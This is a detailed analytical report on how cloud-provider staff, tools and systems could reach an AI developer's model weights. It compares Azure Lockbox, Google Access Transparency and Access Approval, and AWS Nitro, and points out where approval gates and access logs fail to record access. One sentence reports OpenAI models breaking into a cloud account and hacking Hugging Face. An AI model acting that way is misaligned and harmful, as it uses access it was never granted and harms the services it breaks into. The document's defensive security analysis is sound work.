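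The Defense Department could not have found these engineers by examining permissions. Microsoft's sign-in records might also have listed only the escort, so a graph built from the provider's data could have left out the person choosing the commands. Microsoft says it disclosed the escort model to the government, but ProPublica reported that the security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 mentioned neither foreign engineers nor its operations in China. In 2024 a former contractor complained to a Defense Department hotline. The inspector general of the department's IT agency referred the matter to management and closed the case.

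Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems the same week the story appeared. In September, ProPublica reported, the Pentagon barred cloud companies from using China-based staff on its systems and required escorts to be technically qualified in the work they supervise. Logs must now identify both the escort and the person escorted, and record the commands they run, which adds the missing edge to the access graph. A law signed in December 2025 goes further and, according to ProPublica, bans people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from "direct or indirect access" to the Pentagon's cloud systems.

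These rules protect the Pentagon. An AI developer that rents machines from the same provider would have to negotiate its own similar terms, and would first have to know that such an arrangement existed. Other parts of the US government evidently did not get the same protection automatically, since ProPublica reported that Microsoft had also used staff in China to maintain systems for the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

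### How often does this happen?

Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse or breach from these cases. That would require a full count of incidents, and a count of the people with access or of the times they used it. The large cloud providers do not appear to publish either count.

Whether an incident becomes public depends heavily on who has to report it and who happens to ask. Treasury wrote to the Senate because federal law requires agencies to report major incidents. When newspapers asked Google about Barksdale, the company confirmed that he was the second employee it had fired for such a breach. The earlier dismissal seems to have attracted no attention at the time. Microsoft told customers in its notice about the Entra flaw that they did not need to act. This was true, but SecurityWeek argued that the notice disguised a far greater threat.

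First disclosures can also understate a breach. In November 2023, Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* added that the intruder had downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the affected support system, far more people than the earlier figure of 134 customers suggested. Okta's staff had recreated the intruder's report with a filter switched on, and the file was smaller than the one in their logs. Without the filter, the sizes nearly matched. Okta deserves credit for looking again and for hiring an outside forensic firm, steps that many companies would have had no customer pressing them to take. According to Okta, the firm found no further malicious activity.

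BeyondTrust detected its own intruders, and Google said that its investigation had uncovered Ding's theft. Outsiders brought the other four cases to light: users or customers complained in the Barksdale and Okta cases, a researcher found the Entra flaw, and a reporter exposed the escorts. This sample is biased against cases that providers caught themselves, so it doesn't show that they rarely catch misuse by their own staff. A provider that caught an employee early and dismissed him quietly would have little reason to announce it.

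Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got into a customer's account at the cloud company Modal before they hacked Hugging Face. This is the closest case from 2026 that involves both an AI developer and a cloud platform, but it did not involve provider staff.

The lack of a known weight theft is mildly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how likely a theft would be to become known. To use invented figures, if a provider or developer detected 40% of thefts and half of those became public, each theft would have a 20% chance of becoming known. If three independent thefts had taken place, the chance that none became known would be 0.8³, or about 51%. The real detection rate could well be lower for weights copied from a server's memory, because the customer might have no log of the copying and its own copy of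 the weights would still be in place.

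## What do customer approvals and access logs cover, and what do they miss?

In several of these cases, customers could not see that a provider's staff or systems had touched their data, and nobody had asked them beforehand. Microsoft and Google offer controls meant to fix this. An approval gate makes provider staff wait for the customer's consent, and an access log shows the customer what the staff did. Microsoft Azure has an approval gate called Customer Lockbox. Google Cloud has a gate called Access Approval and a log called Access Transparency.

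A developer that uses these controls can include some provider staff in its access graph. On Azure, for example, it can draw an edge from "Microsoft support engineer" to its inference server and label it as requiring approval from someone at the developer. But that label is accurate only for requests that go through the approval process, and both companies publish exceptions.

### How Customer Lockbox works on Azure

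The customer has to turn on Customer Lockbox. *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* (Miller, 2026) explains that a Global Administrator must enable it for the whole organisation and cannot enable it for a single subscription, Azure's unit for grouping and billing resources. Lockbox is free, but the organisation needs an Azure support plan from Microsoft, which could exclude companies that buy support elsewhere.

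Microsoft describes a typical request as follows:

1. Someone at the customer opens a support ticket about a fault she cannot fix.
2. A Microsoft support engineer tries to solve it with standard tools and the data that the service generates about itself.
3. If that fails, he or a colleague from the engineering team asks for temporary privileges through Microsoft's just-in-time access system.
4. The system evaluates the request by factors such as which resources it covers, how the engineer signed in and what level of permission he wants. Depending on the rules, a manager at Microsoft may also have to approve.
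5. If the work requires direct access to customer data, the system creates a Lockbox request and withholds access until the customer answers.
6. The customer's approvers receive an email and sign in to Azure, where they can read both the request and the original ticket.
7. If they approve, the engineer gets access for the period stated in the request. If they deny it, or nobody answers within four days, he gets none.

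Microsoft can also start this process without a ticket if it finds the problem itself. In either case, Microsoft decides at step 5 whether the work needs direct access to customer data. If Microsoft decides it doesn't, the customer never hears about the work.

The subscription's Owners and anyone with a dedicated approver role can approve requests for resources in that subscription. Only a Global Administrator can approve a request that concerns the organisation's whole directory. Approvers must already hold their role when Lockbox starts to process the request. Many organisations let administrators activate powerful roles only when needed. If no Owner has activated the role by the time a request arrives, no Owner can approve it. A developer that works this way should therefore give somebody the dedicated approver role permanently.

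An approver can also be a service principal, an identity that belongs to a program. This could speed up responses, but if a developer's program approved every request, the approval step would record access without restricting it.

The approvers' accounts and the mailbox that receives the notices belong in the developer's access graph, since an attacker who controls an approver's account can approve access requests for the customer. Azure's email notices link to the approval page, whereas Microsoft leaves sign-in links out of the notices for the separate Lockbox for its office software, Microsoft 365. An attacker could imitate an Azure notice to steal an approver's password, so it is safer for approvers to open the portal themselves.

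Azure's logs record when someone creates, approves or denies a request and when a request expires. Microsoft does not describe an Azure log of what the engineer does after gaining access. For Microsoft 365, it says the engineer's actions appear in the customer's audit log under the name "Microsoft Operator". Microsoft 365 requests expire after 12 hours and access lasts at most four hours, while Microsoft states no maximum access time for Azure.

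### A new approver role that Microsoft withdrew

Only Global Administrators can answer requests about the whole directory, so a developer may have to give someone this role just to answer them. Global Administrators can reach so much that each additional one creates new paths to the weights.

In June 2026 Microsoft documented a much narrower role, whose only permission was to approve or deny support engineers' requests for data in Entra ID (*Entra Customer Lockbox Approver*, 2026). In *New admin role in Microsoft Entra*, Topedia expected this role to replace the Global Administrator role for these requests.

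*Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) shows that Microsoft removed the role from its documentation on July 1, with a note that it would stay out "until the team give the go-ahead". A developer should therefore check that the role exists in its own directory before relying on it. The removal does not affect the approver role for single subscriptions, which is the one a developer would normally use for an inference server.

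### What Customer Lockbox leaves out

Microsoft lists 42 services that Lockbox covers, and Topedia gave the same number in June 2026. The list includes Azure Storage and Virtual Machines, so Lockbox can cover both the checkpoints and the inference servers of a developer that rents infrastructure. It does not include Key Vault, where Azure customers usually keep encryption keys, or Azure Machine Learning, a managed service for training and running models.

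Microsoft does not explain these omissions. There may be nothing to approve because no engineer can reach a key in Key Vault. But an engineer might also have a route to the key service that does not trigger an approval request. A developer cannot tell which is true from outside and would have to ask Microsoft.

"OpenAI" is on the list too, but this probably doesn't protect OpenAI's weights. The customer there is a business using OpenAI's models through Azure. Presumably, Lockbox would send that business requests to approve access to its own data, and would not send OpenAI requests to approve access to the model.

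Even for covered services, Microsoft names several situations in which staff can see data without a Lockbox request. The broadest is an emergency outside standard procedures, such as a need to restore a service, prevent data loss or corruption, or investigate a security or abuse incident. Microsoft says such events are rare and most do not require access to customer data. Outside auditors check the controls on this access and report on them under the SOC 2 standard. But Microsoft decides what counts as an emergency, and because abuse investigations are included, a false alarm about a training job could give staff access to the data without the developer's consent.

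Another exception covers engineers who see customer data by accident while troubleshooting the platform. Microsoft's example is a network team that captures traffic on a device and picks up some customer data. This should rarely matter for weights, because a short capture would contain only a small part of a multi-terabyte model, and the fragment would be unreadable if the developer had encrypted the traffic. Microsoft recommends customer-managed keys as further protection, but these ordinarily protect stored data, so the developer would still have to encrypt the traffic separately.

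Legal demands do not trigger a Lockbox request either. A developer may still learn of a demand through Microsoft's separate process for government requests, but the approver has no chance to refuse access.

Miller recommends that customers first manage their encryption keys well, then use Lockbox mainly to make access auditable. That order seems right for model weights, since an engineer who gets past Lockbox to an encrypted checkpoint still can't read it without the key. Key management doesn't protect the weights on the inference server, where they are already decrypted.

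### What Google records in Access Transparency

According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, every Google Cloud organisation now has Access Transparency on by default. However, the product page *Access Transparency and Access Approval* still lists a support plan as a requirement, so a developer should confirm the setting in its own console.

Log entries arrive in "near real time". Google's sample entry reached the logging system about 13 seconds after its timestamp, but the sample only illustrates the format, so actual delays may differ.

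The table compares what a developer would want to know with what an entry contains.

| Question | What the entry contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access? | Job family, employer, the country of the person's office and the country she worked from | Her name, or any number that would identify her |
| What did she do? | The resource, the type of action and the highest level of permission involved | How much data she read |
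| When? | The time to a fraction of a second | Nothing important |
| Why? | One of five reasons, with a case number if the customer had opened a ticket | Google's internal ticket numbers |

A DATA_READ entry in the permission field means that the employee had permission to read customer data, but Google warns that it does not confirm that she read any. Because the log also lacks a size field, it is hard to tell harmless access from theft. An engineer who glanced at one small file and one who copied terabytes could leave similar entries, although the developer might notice the copying in its own network records if the data crossed a network it monitors.

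The five reasons are a customer's support request, Google's own troubleshooting, a response to an outage or alert, a review for security or abuse, and a legal demand. The developer can check a support request against its own tickets. It usually can't check Google's own troubleshooting this way, because Google does not share the reference numbers of internal investigations.

Google also labels one kind of AI agent in the log. Entries for access by an AI support agent show the job title "Support Agent" and question marks in place of both countries, so a developer can give these agents their own node in the graph. Google does not explain how it classifies AI Operator, its agent for handling incidents. If Google treats AI Operator as an ordinary automated system, its actions would not appear in the log.

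That is because Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* exempts standard automated systems. Google creates no entry in any of these cases:

- The law forbids Google to tell the customer.
- The customer let the employee in through its own permission policies.
- The access does not target customer data, as when an employee asks for the average size of records across many customers.
- The employee sees only public identifiers or the names of resources, such as buckets and virtual servers.
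- One of Google's standard automated systems makes the access, using code that several people have reviewed.

The exemption for employees to whom the customer has granted access does little harm. The permission appears in the customer's own policies, so a complete access graph already includes it. Google also records these employees' activity in the customer's ordinary audit log if that log is turned on.

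Automated systems are a bigger gap. Google has good reasons not to log everything they do, since they constantly do routine work such as checking stored files for corruption. Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls* explains that nobody can view or export the content these systems handle. It adds that if a person uses an automated path to reach content, Google treats this as human access, which belongs in the log. But Google identifies a standard system by checking where its code came from and who reviewed it. If someone got harmful code through that review, the code would presumably qualify as a standard system, and its access would not appear in the customer's log. Access Transparency therefore does little to reveal an attack through the update pipeline, which is one of the few provider-side routes to weights in every state.

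Access logs also have a gap on Vertex AI, Google's managed service for running models. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency*, Google does not log all staff access when a customer has trained its own model and serves it from a custom container, which is a package that holds a program and everything the program needs to run. This would include a developer with its own model and its own serving software. Google Cloud's *Supported services* carries a similar warning for Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which appears to be Vertex AI's successor. It has no such warning for Compute Engine, Google's service for virtual servers, so a developer that runs its own servers there should get better coverage.

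### How Google asks for consent

Access Approval adds a customer approval step to access logging. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* explains that an employee who needs customer data must send the customer a request, by email or through a messaging service that software can read. The customer approves or denies it in Google's console or through an API, and can revoke an approval while it is still active. A cryptographic signature protects each request against tampering. Google manages the signing key by default, but customers can supply their own.

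Even after a customer approves a request, the employee still needs the right privileges within Google. A customer can also choose a stricter policy that accepts only requests that come from its own support tickets. Consent applies only to the services the customer has enrolled, which by default are all the services that support the feature.

The coverage of the two companies' controls is similar, with differences for keys:

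| What the developer uses | Customer Lockbox (Azure) | Access Transparency (Google) | Access Approval (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for checkpoints | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Virtual servers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | Not applicable | Covered | Covered |
| Standard key service | Key Vault not listed | Cloud KMS covered | Cloud KMS covered |
| Managed service for running models | Azure Machine Learning not listed | Partly covered | Partly covered |

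In September 2026, Google Cloud's list for Access Approval also included Cloud HSM, which keeps keys in dedicated hardware, and its external key manager. A developer on Google Cloud can therefore use Access Approval for both the storage that holds its encrypted checkpoints and the service that decrypts them. Of the two, Lockbox's list includes only the storage.

Everything that Access Transparency leaves out also bypasses Access Approval. Google can also approve a request on the customer's behalf when there is an urgent threat to its own services or to any customer's services or content. It marks the request as "auto approved" and still logs the access. *Introducing Access Approval and new Access Transparency services*, Google Cloud's first announcement of Access Approval, already had a footnote exempting access that was required by law or necessary to resolve an outage or security incident.

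Some customers may be able to avoid automatic approval. In July 2026, Google Cloud stated in its overview that it disabled automatic approval for EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners, two products for customers with strict rules about who controls their data. By September it had removed that statement. The products may have changed, or only the text, so a developer that needs this protection should have it written into its contract. Google also suggests signing approvals with the customer's own key and using Key Access Justifications, a control over decryption that depends on who holds the key.

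### Why AWS relies on having no door

AWS does not appear to offer a general counterpart to Customer Lockbox or Access Approval. Customers can disable AWS's support roles, but those roles do not give access to customer data, so leaving them enabled is not consent for anyone to read the customer's weights.

AWS's statements about operator access imply that customer approval would be unnecessary. If nobody at AWS can log in to the machines or read the virtual servers' memory, there is no access for a customer to approve. A system without such access avoids waits for approval, mistaken approvals, and misuse of emergency exceptions. It also avoids the "alert fatigue" that Miller warns poorly targeted Lockbox requests could cause, in which approvers see so many notices that they stop reading them carefully.

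But the argument works only for services that have no operator access. AWS has not made that claim for its storage service, S3, and its ban on remote access to customer data has exceptions, such as fraud prevention. These exceptions would serve no purpose if access were impossible everywhere. Where access is possible, a customer would benefit from an approval step and an access log, even if AWS seldom used the exceptions.

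### One memory dump under three schemes

Suppose a developer runs its model on a rented virtual server that keeps crashing. The provider's engineer suspects a fault in the hypervisor and wants a memory dump, which would include decrypted weights.

On Azure, the engineer cannot find the fault with standard tools, so he requests temporary access. Virtual Machines are on the Lockbox list, and a memory dump clearly involves customer data, so the subscription's Owner should receive a request. She sees that the ticket concerns the crashing server and approves the request. The log records that someone created the request and that she approved it, but it may not show her what the engineer copied.

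On Google Cloud, support staff have access only to less sensitive data, so they would have to pass the ticket to an engineer with greater privileges. If the developer has enrolled Compute Engine in Access Approval, the engineer must wait for the developer's consent. Afterwards, Access Transparency records the server's name, the type of action, the case number and a reference to the approval. The developer can match all of these against its own ticket, but the entry doesn't show how much memory the engineer read.

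AWS says its staff cannot read the memory, so an AWS engineer would have to ask the developer to make the dump and send it. The developer consents by sending the file, with no separate approval step. The only record may be the ticket and the developer's own log of who made the dump.

The developer could do the same on Azure or Google Cloud. Neither approval gate would stop a hurried administrator from attaching the dump to the ticket, so for its approvals to be effective, the developer must also control what its staff attach to tickets.

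Whoever approves the request must understand what is in the dump. A ticket about a crashing server may not mention weights, and an approver who does not know how inference works could mistake the dump for a technical log. Microsoft's digital escorts similarly approved commands they did not understand. The approval also limits how long the engineer can use the server, but not how long the provider keeps the dump. If the engineer's access ends after four hours, the dump may still be in a support system months later, where other people could open it. The developer would need a separate agreement about storing and deleting it.

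Now suppose that the same fault brings down thousands of servers at 3 a.m. and the engineer needs the dump urgently.

Microsoft can treat this as an emergency and skip Lockbox. The Owner then receives nothing to approve, and Lockbox logs no request. Microsoft does not describe any other notice to the customer.

Google can approve the request automatically. The developer cannot prevent the access, but it should see an auto-approved request and a log entry that gives a production alert as the reason. If the entry arrives within a minute, a program that watches the log could shut the server down before someone finishes copying 2 terabytes, which takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and a bit under three minutes at 100. A person who has to wake up and read the alert would probably be too late on the faster connection. Shutting down a server during an outage has obvious drawbacks,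 so a developer might decide to accept the risk of a copy instead.

On AWS, an outage should not give engineers access to a server's memory. If the design provides no way to read that memory, the engineer must restart the server or diagnose the fault by other means, even in an emergency. AWS accepts slower diagnosis in some cases in return for a stronger guarantee. The developer depends heavily on that guarantee, because if AWS is wrong about its design, no approval request or access log will reveal the error.

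### How much can a provider's own records prove?

Google Cloud promises to access data only for reasons necessary to provide the service, and it introduced Access Transparency partly to answer the question "how can you verify that we are adhering to this claim?" The log allows some verification. A developer can open a ticket that requires access, approve the request and check that a matching entry appears. It can look for support entries without a ticket, or for access from a country where the provider has promised not to employ support staff. It can also copy entries to a system outside the provider's control as they arrive, so the provider cannot later edit the only copy.

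All of these checks start from an entry, so they cannot find access that never produced one. The test Microsoft proposes for Microsoft 365 has much the same problem. When customers ask how they can know that Microsoft follows the approval process, it tells them to compare the emails they have received with the request history in its administration portal. If an engineer had gained access without making a request, there would be no email and no entry in the history, so the two would still match.

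How reassuring an empty log is depends on what the developer is worried about. Let p be the chance that somebody at the provider accessed the weights in a given month, and c the chance that such access would produce a log entry. If the log is empty, the chance that somebody accessed them anyway is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p).

As an invented example, suppose p is 1%. For an employee who uses the normal support tools, c might be 95%, and an empty log reduces the chance from 1% to about 0.05%. For someone who can change the hypervisor or the logging software, c might be close to zero, and an empty log leaves the chance at about 1%.

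Approval gates have the same weakness, because the provider's software controls whether the customer is asked for consent. Signing approvals with the customer's own key would make them harder to forge, but it would not stop a tool that never checks for approval. The customer's key blocks access only if the data cannot be decrypted without it, and the weights on a running server are already decrypted.

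If an engineer like Barksdale, who used powerful access that his job gave him, looked at a business customer's data today, Access Transparency would probably log it. The customer could then ask why there was no ticket. Customer approvals and access logs would have helped much less with the Entra flaw. An outsider could have exploited it without any Microsoft engineer requesting access, so Lockbox presumably would not have been involved. The outsider might even have been able to approve Lockbox requests while acting as a Global Administrator.

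An arrangement like Microsoft's digital escorts could also mislead a customer that relies on logged locations. Google's log entries give the country of the person who accesses the customer's data. If an employee in one country typed commands for an engineer in another, the entry would presumably show only the employee's country. No evidence suggests that Google does this, but a customer could not rule it out from the location field.

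Independent auditors can provide some of the missing evidence because they can look at internal records that customers never see, including records of emergency access. Internal and outside auditors check Google Cloud's controls, and its security investigators are separate from the engineering and operations teams, which makes it harder for one team to hide its own misconduct. But an audit usually examines samples from a past period, and even if it finds that a process worked in general, an AI developer still won't know whether anyone used an exception on its servers last week. The developer could ask the provider for a regular count of emergency access to the developer's resources, confirmed by an auditor, though neither company describes this as a standard part of these products.

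An approval gate therefore justifies marking some edges in the access graph as conditional on the developer's approval, namely those from support staff and from engineers who use the official tools. Edges from people who can declare an emergency need a different label, since these people can get access without the developer's consent. Edges from the teams that write the hypervisor, the automated systems and the gate should remain unconditional unless the developer has other evidence about them.

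## Can a server be designed so that no provider employee can log in?

AWS says that the Nitro System, which runs every virtual server it has launched since early 2018, already works this way.

### How the Nitro System keeps operators out

AWS vice president Liguori explains in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the machine, so they could read the memory of any virtual server on it. Liguori says that Nitro has no equivalent of a "root" user, the account with unrestricted access on most servers.

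The system has three main components, plus a set of interfaces for staff:

- Nitro Cards are circuit boards designed by AWS. They control the server and handle its storage and network traffic, and they are physically separate from the main board with its processors and memory.
- The Nitro Security Chip makes sure the server starts with approved firmware and blocks unauthorised changes to it.
- The Nitro Hypervisor divides memory and processors among virtual servers. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, describes it as minimal, with no shell and no SSH, the standard tool for remote login.
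- Administrative interfaces let staff perform a fixed set of maintenance tasks. According to AWS, none of them can give an operator access to customer data on the server.

Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of a review by NCC Group, describe how staff use these interfaces:

1. An operator receives a token that works only for the resources it names and soon expires.
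2. She sends a maintenance request with the token, and the server checks for itself that she has permission.
3. A quota limits how many resources she can affect in a given period.
4. The system logs the request, even if it fails, and AWS monitors the log for suspicious patterns.

Operators cannot run commands of their own, move data to another server or install a special version of the software on one customer's server. Unlike the approval gates on Azure and Google Cloud, which both have emergency exceptions, the design also rules out emergency procedures that bypass the protections. Redford and Kuan liken the damage a malicious operator could cause to that of a small hardware failure. The operator might be able to interrupt some servers but could not read the data on them.

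In the earlier formula for who can get readable weights alone, (C ∩ K) ∪ M, the set M contained everyone who could read the server's memory. It has three parts:

M = L ∪ U ∪ P.

People in L can log in or use a maintenance tool that reads memory. Those in U can change the software beneath the virtual server, and those in P can attack the hardware physically. Nitro is meant to make L empty, which would leave

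(C ∩ K) ∪ U ∪ P.

The design makes some faults harder to fix. In rare cases, AWS engineers cannot diagnose a subtle problem on the production server, so they work with the customer, at its request, to reproduce the problem on separate debugging hardware. Engineers presumably have much more access to that hardware, since its purpose is to show them what they cannot see on production servers. A developer that agrees to this should load random numbers in place of its weights if the fault still appears without the real ones.

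### What NCC Group reviewed

AWS hired NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022 to check its claims about Nitro. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), released on May 3, says the reviewers assessed seven claims and judged that the architecture fully supported each one. The table shows what each claim would mean for weights.

| AWS's claim | Edge it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Employees have no way to log in to the host | Engineer → plaintext weights in memory | Changes to the host's software |
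| No administrative interface can access customer content on the host | Maintenance tool → plaintext weights in memory | Interfaces elsewhere in AWS's control plane |
| Employees have no way to access content on local storage or encrypted network disks | Engineer → checkpoints on the server's disks | Unencrypted network disks, which customers can still choose, and other storage services |
| Employees have no way to access encrypted data crossing the network | Network engineer → weights in transit | Traffic that nobody has encrypted |
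| Administrative interfaces always require authentication and authorisation | Unauthorised employee → maintenance tools | Misuse by authorised operators |
| AWS always logs access to these interfaces | None, but it makes misuse easier to detect | AWS keeps the log |
| Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service | Lone engineer → host software | People who can jointly approve and sign a change |

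Liguori quotes NCC Group as having "found no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" AWS's claims. The reviewers also considered AWS's own developers as possible attackers, and concluded that neither an operator nor a Nitro developer could add unauthorised functions to the system under AWS's procedures for writing and approving software. This is useful evidence about the last row of the table, which covers the most dangerous route left after AWS removes logins.

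The finding applies to the design as AWS presented it. Redford and Kuan relied mostly on interviews with the Nitro team, including its lead engineer, and on documents that AWS supplied. They read the internal documents on an AWS system and made no copies. They did no hands-on testing and say they cannot vouch that what AWS told them is accurate or confirm that the implementation matches the design.

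They also left several parts of the system out of scope:

- the general control plane for AWS's virtual servers
- the code of the hypervisor and firmware, and the software on the Nitro Cards
- the cards themselves
- the data centres and their physical security

NCC Group examined the interfaces that manage the host but not the wider control plane, through which someone might still copy a server without logging in to it.

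Redford and Kuan give no assurance about changes AWS makes later, whether by choice or under compulsion, such as a government order to add a way in. Their review is now more than three years old.

The review still makes a hidden support login much less likely. For one to exist, AWS would have had to conceal it from specialists who questioned its engineers for several weeks, or those engineers would have had to be unaware of it. The review is much weaker evidence against a bug in the hypervisor, because NCC Group did not assess the hypervisor's code. To get stronger evidence, a developer would want an outside firm to examine the code, try to break into a production host, and repeat both as AWS releases new hardware.

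The later EKS review does not fill these gaps, because a developer's inference servers would usually be worker nodes, which do the computing, rather than part of the control plane. AWS leaves the secure configuration of those nodes to customers, except in two modes where AWS manages them.

### What AWS promises in its contract

When NCC Group's report came out, AWS (2023) added a clause about Nitro to its Service Terms, which apply to every AWS customer. In the clause, AWS states that its personnel have no access to "Your Content" on Nitro servers, and no technical means to read, copy, extract or modify it. AWS promises the same for encrypted disks attached to those servers. The terms AWS (2026) updated on May 11 contain the same wording.

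For a developer that rents servers, "Your Content" should include the weights it puts on them. A contract clause also gives the developer more assurance than a technical description does, because AWS would be in breach if it secretly built a way to access the servers.

But AWS makes this promise only for virtual servers and the encrypted disks attached to them. It does not mention storage buckets, backup copies of disks, or disks that a customer has detached. A developer that stores checkpoints in S3 and loads them onto a Nitro server therefore has the promise only for the copy on the server. Customers with enough bargaining power could ask AWS to extend it to every copy of the weights.

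Under the AWS Service Terms, customers should not process sensitive data on preview or beta services unless AWS tells them otherwise. A developer trying a new accelerator server before its general release should therefore ask AWS whether the Nitro promise already applies, and use a less valuable model until it has an answer.

### What EC2 instance attestation adds

Removing AWS's operators does not stop the developer's own administrators, who might be able to log in to the virtual server and copy the weights. A developer could already build a server without any login, but could not prove that a given running server had that configuration. In September 2025, AWS (2025) released EC2 instance attestation, which makes it possible to check this, including on servers with GPUs and AI chips.

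The process has four steps:

1. The developer builds a machine image, a file containing everything the virtual server will run. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends removing all interactive access, including only trusted software, blocking access with a firewall and making every file system read-only.
2. The developer calculates a reference measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the image's contents.
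3. When a server starts from the image, a security module called NitroTPM supplies a signed measurement of what it is running.
4. Whoever needs to trust the server compares the two. AWS's key service can make the comparison and refuse to decrypt anything for a server that doesn't match.

This also helps against some routes through the provider. If someone at AWS used the control plane to start a copy of the developer's server with a management agent added to its image, the measurement would change, and the copy should fail the check before it could decrypt the weights.

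The measurement covers the developer's image but not AWS's hypervisor beneath it. Attestation can therefore show that the developer's software is unchanged, but it can't rule out that the hypervisor is reading that software's memory.

### What AWS has proved about the hypervisor

In 2026, AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine, which addresses part of this problem. It is a small program that sits underneath the rest of the hypervisor and separates it from customers' virtual servers. The engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual server can use (Mulligan, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, 2025). The rest of the hypervisor has to go through the engine and, according to Saidi in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, cannot access customers' data directly.

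This could shrink U considerably. On an ordinary host, anyone who can get a change into the hypervisor could let it read memory. With the engine in place, a malicious change elsewhere in the hypervisor should fail, so an attacker would have to alter the engine, the firmware or the hardware.

AWS has also formally verified parts of the engine. Engineers write a precise mathematical model of a program and prove that certain properties hold in every state the model allows. Ordinary tests check only the cases somebody has thought to try. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs checked by a computer, up from the 260,000 that Mulligan reported in December 2025. The proofs establish three kinds of property:

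- Functional correctness means that each verified operation does what its specification requires. The same proofs exclude memory errors and crashes at run time.
- Integrity means that operations on one virtual server do not change another's private state.
- Confidentiality means that an observer elsewhere in the system cannot learn a virtual server's private state.

The confidentiality proof compares two possible states of the machine. Write s ~ t if an observer cannot tell state s from state t. In simplified form, the engineers prove that

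s ~ t implies step(s) ~ step(t),

where step is any operation the proof covers. Let s be a machine with a developer's weights in memory and t the same machine with random numbers in their place. If the observer cannot distinguish the two at the start, he still cannot after one operation, and therefore not after a million. The proof makes an exception for information that a virtual server is allowed to release, which it must do to be of any use.

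The proofs do not yet cover the whole engine. Chong and colleagues list them as complete for the main operations that manage virtual machines, but only partly complete for the handling of certain processor faults. The management of PCI devices and a component that delivers interrupts to virtual machines are not yet covered. The lack of proofs for PCI device management is especially relevant to AI servers, because PCI is the standard connection for add-on hardware, including most accelerators, and a device attached this way can often read main memory directly.

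The engine is also available only on servers with Graviton5, AWS's own general-purpose processor. Large models run mostly on accelerators, and servers with accelerators may use a different general-purpose processor. A developer should ask AWS whether the engine runs on the server types it rents. If it doesn't, the proofs don't cover the machines that hold the developer's weights.

Even a complete proof would depend on assumptions, including, according to Saidi, that the hardware is correct and that so is the compiler, the program that turns the engine's source code into processor instructions. A developer also has to trust that AWS has deployed the code it verified. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. They could then check the mathematics, but they would still need evidence of what each server is running. According to Wilson, AWS had earlier proved properties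 of its boot firmware and of the part of the Nitro Controller that receives administrative requests.

### Does Mantle protect a supplier's weights?

Mantle is the software that runs models on Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* lists the latest GPT and Claude models among those available through Mantle's endpoint. These models' weights are secret, so their developers have a lot at stake in who can access the machines that run them.

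AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a system that gives AWS operators no technical means of accessing customer data. Mantle follows the design of Nitro, which bans logins to the host, and extends the ban to the environment where the inference software runs. AWS says it has not installed SSH, serial consoles or its own remote-session tool anywhere in Mantle. AWS must sign and verify software updates before it can deploy them. The services that handle weights and process prompts also use attestation, which provides signed evidence of the software they run.

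AWS promises that no operator from AWS, the customer or the model provider can access customer data "such as inference prompts or completions", but it makes no such promise about the model weights.

The design probably gives weights much of the same protection while a model is running, because an engineer who cannot log in to a machine cannot copy its weights that way, whoever owns them. AWS also mentions weights when it describes the attested services, so its engineers evidently considered them.

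But weights also exist outside the running service, because they must be stored, moved between regions and loaded onto servers. AWS does not explain in its description of Mantle who can read the stored copies or who can use their encryption keys. A storage engineer who could do both could obtain the weights without logging in to Mantle.

Suppliers also depend on AWS to check the attestations. AWS builds and signs the software, owns the accounts and operates the service that produces the measurements. It does not say that suppliers receive the measurements or can stop a server with the wrong measurement from loading their weights. The Nitro clause in the Service Terms may not help, because it protects a customer's content, and a supplier's model runs on servers in AWS's own account. Suppliers have separate agreements with AWS, which may contain stronger terms. A supplier should look for a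 promise that no AWS employee can read, copy or export its weights in storage, in transit or in use.

AWS has also dropped a statement about operator access from its documentation. *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* said that all Bedrock models benefit from Mantle's operator-free design. A later version, *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, omits that sentence, although it still says both endpoints use Mantle. The change may be only editorial, and AWS's post about the design still makes the claim, but a supplier that relies on it should ask AWS to confirm it in writing.

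### How other hosts handle logins

Google and Microsoft restrict host access but do not make the same general claim. Google lets a few infrastructure teams open a shell on production machines, and Microsoft grants its engineers temporary privileges. The access graph therefore needs conditional edges from staff to running servers in both cases.

These differences don't prove that weights are safer at AWS, because Google and Microsoft also sell confidential virtual machines. These use the processor's hardware to keep memory secret from the host, so a provider engineer with a shell on the host could not easily read it. A developer should compare the specific products it would use.

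Oracle and specialised GPU clouds also rent bare-metal servers, on which the customer's operating system runs directly on the hardware, with no provider hypervisor for staff to log in to. But data-centre servers normally have a management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the machine, open a remote console or update firmware. If provider staff can reach that controller, they may be able to start the server with different software or tamper with its firmware. The provider also has to wipe the machine thoroughly between customers, or one tenant could leave malicious firmware for the next.

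For each host, a developer needs to know who can open a console on the machine or its management controller, whether that changes in an emergency, and whether an outsider has tested these access limits. A contract that forbids staff to log in is weaker protection than a machine with no login, but much better than an unwritten assumption that staff won't log in.

### Which edges remain

The largest remaining edge comes from the people and systems that can update the host. Nitro makes this route harder for one person to exploit, since AWS requires several checks on each change and does not let operators install special software on a single customer's server. An attacker would have to send a malicious update to many servers, where more people might notice it, or compromise the deployment system.

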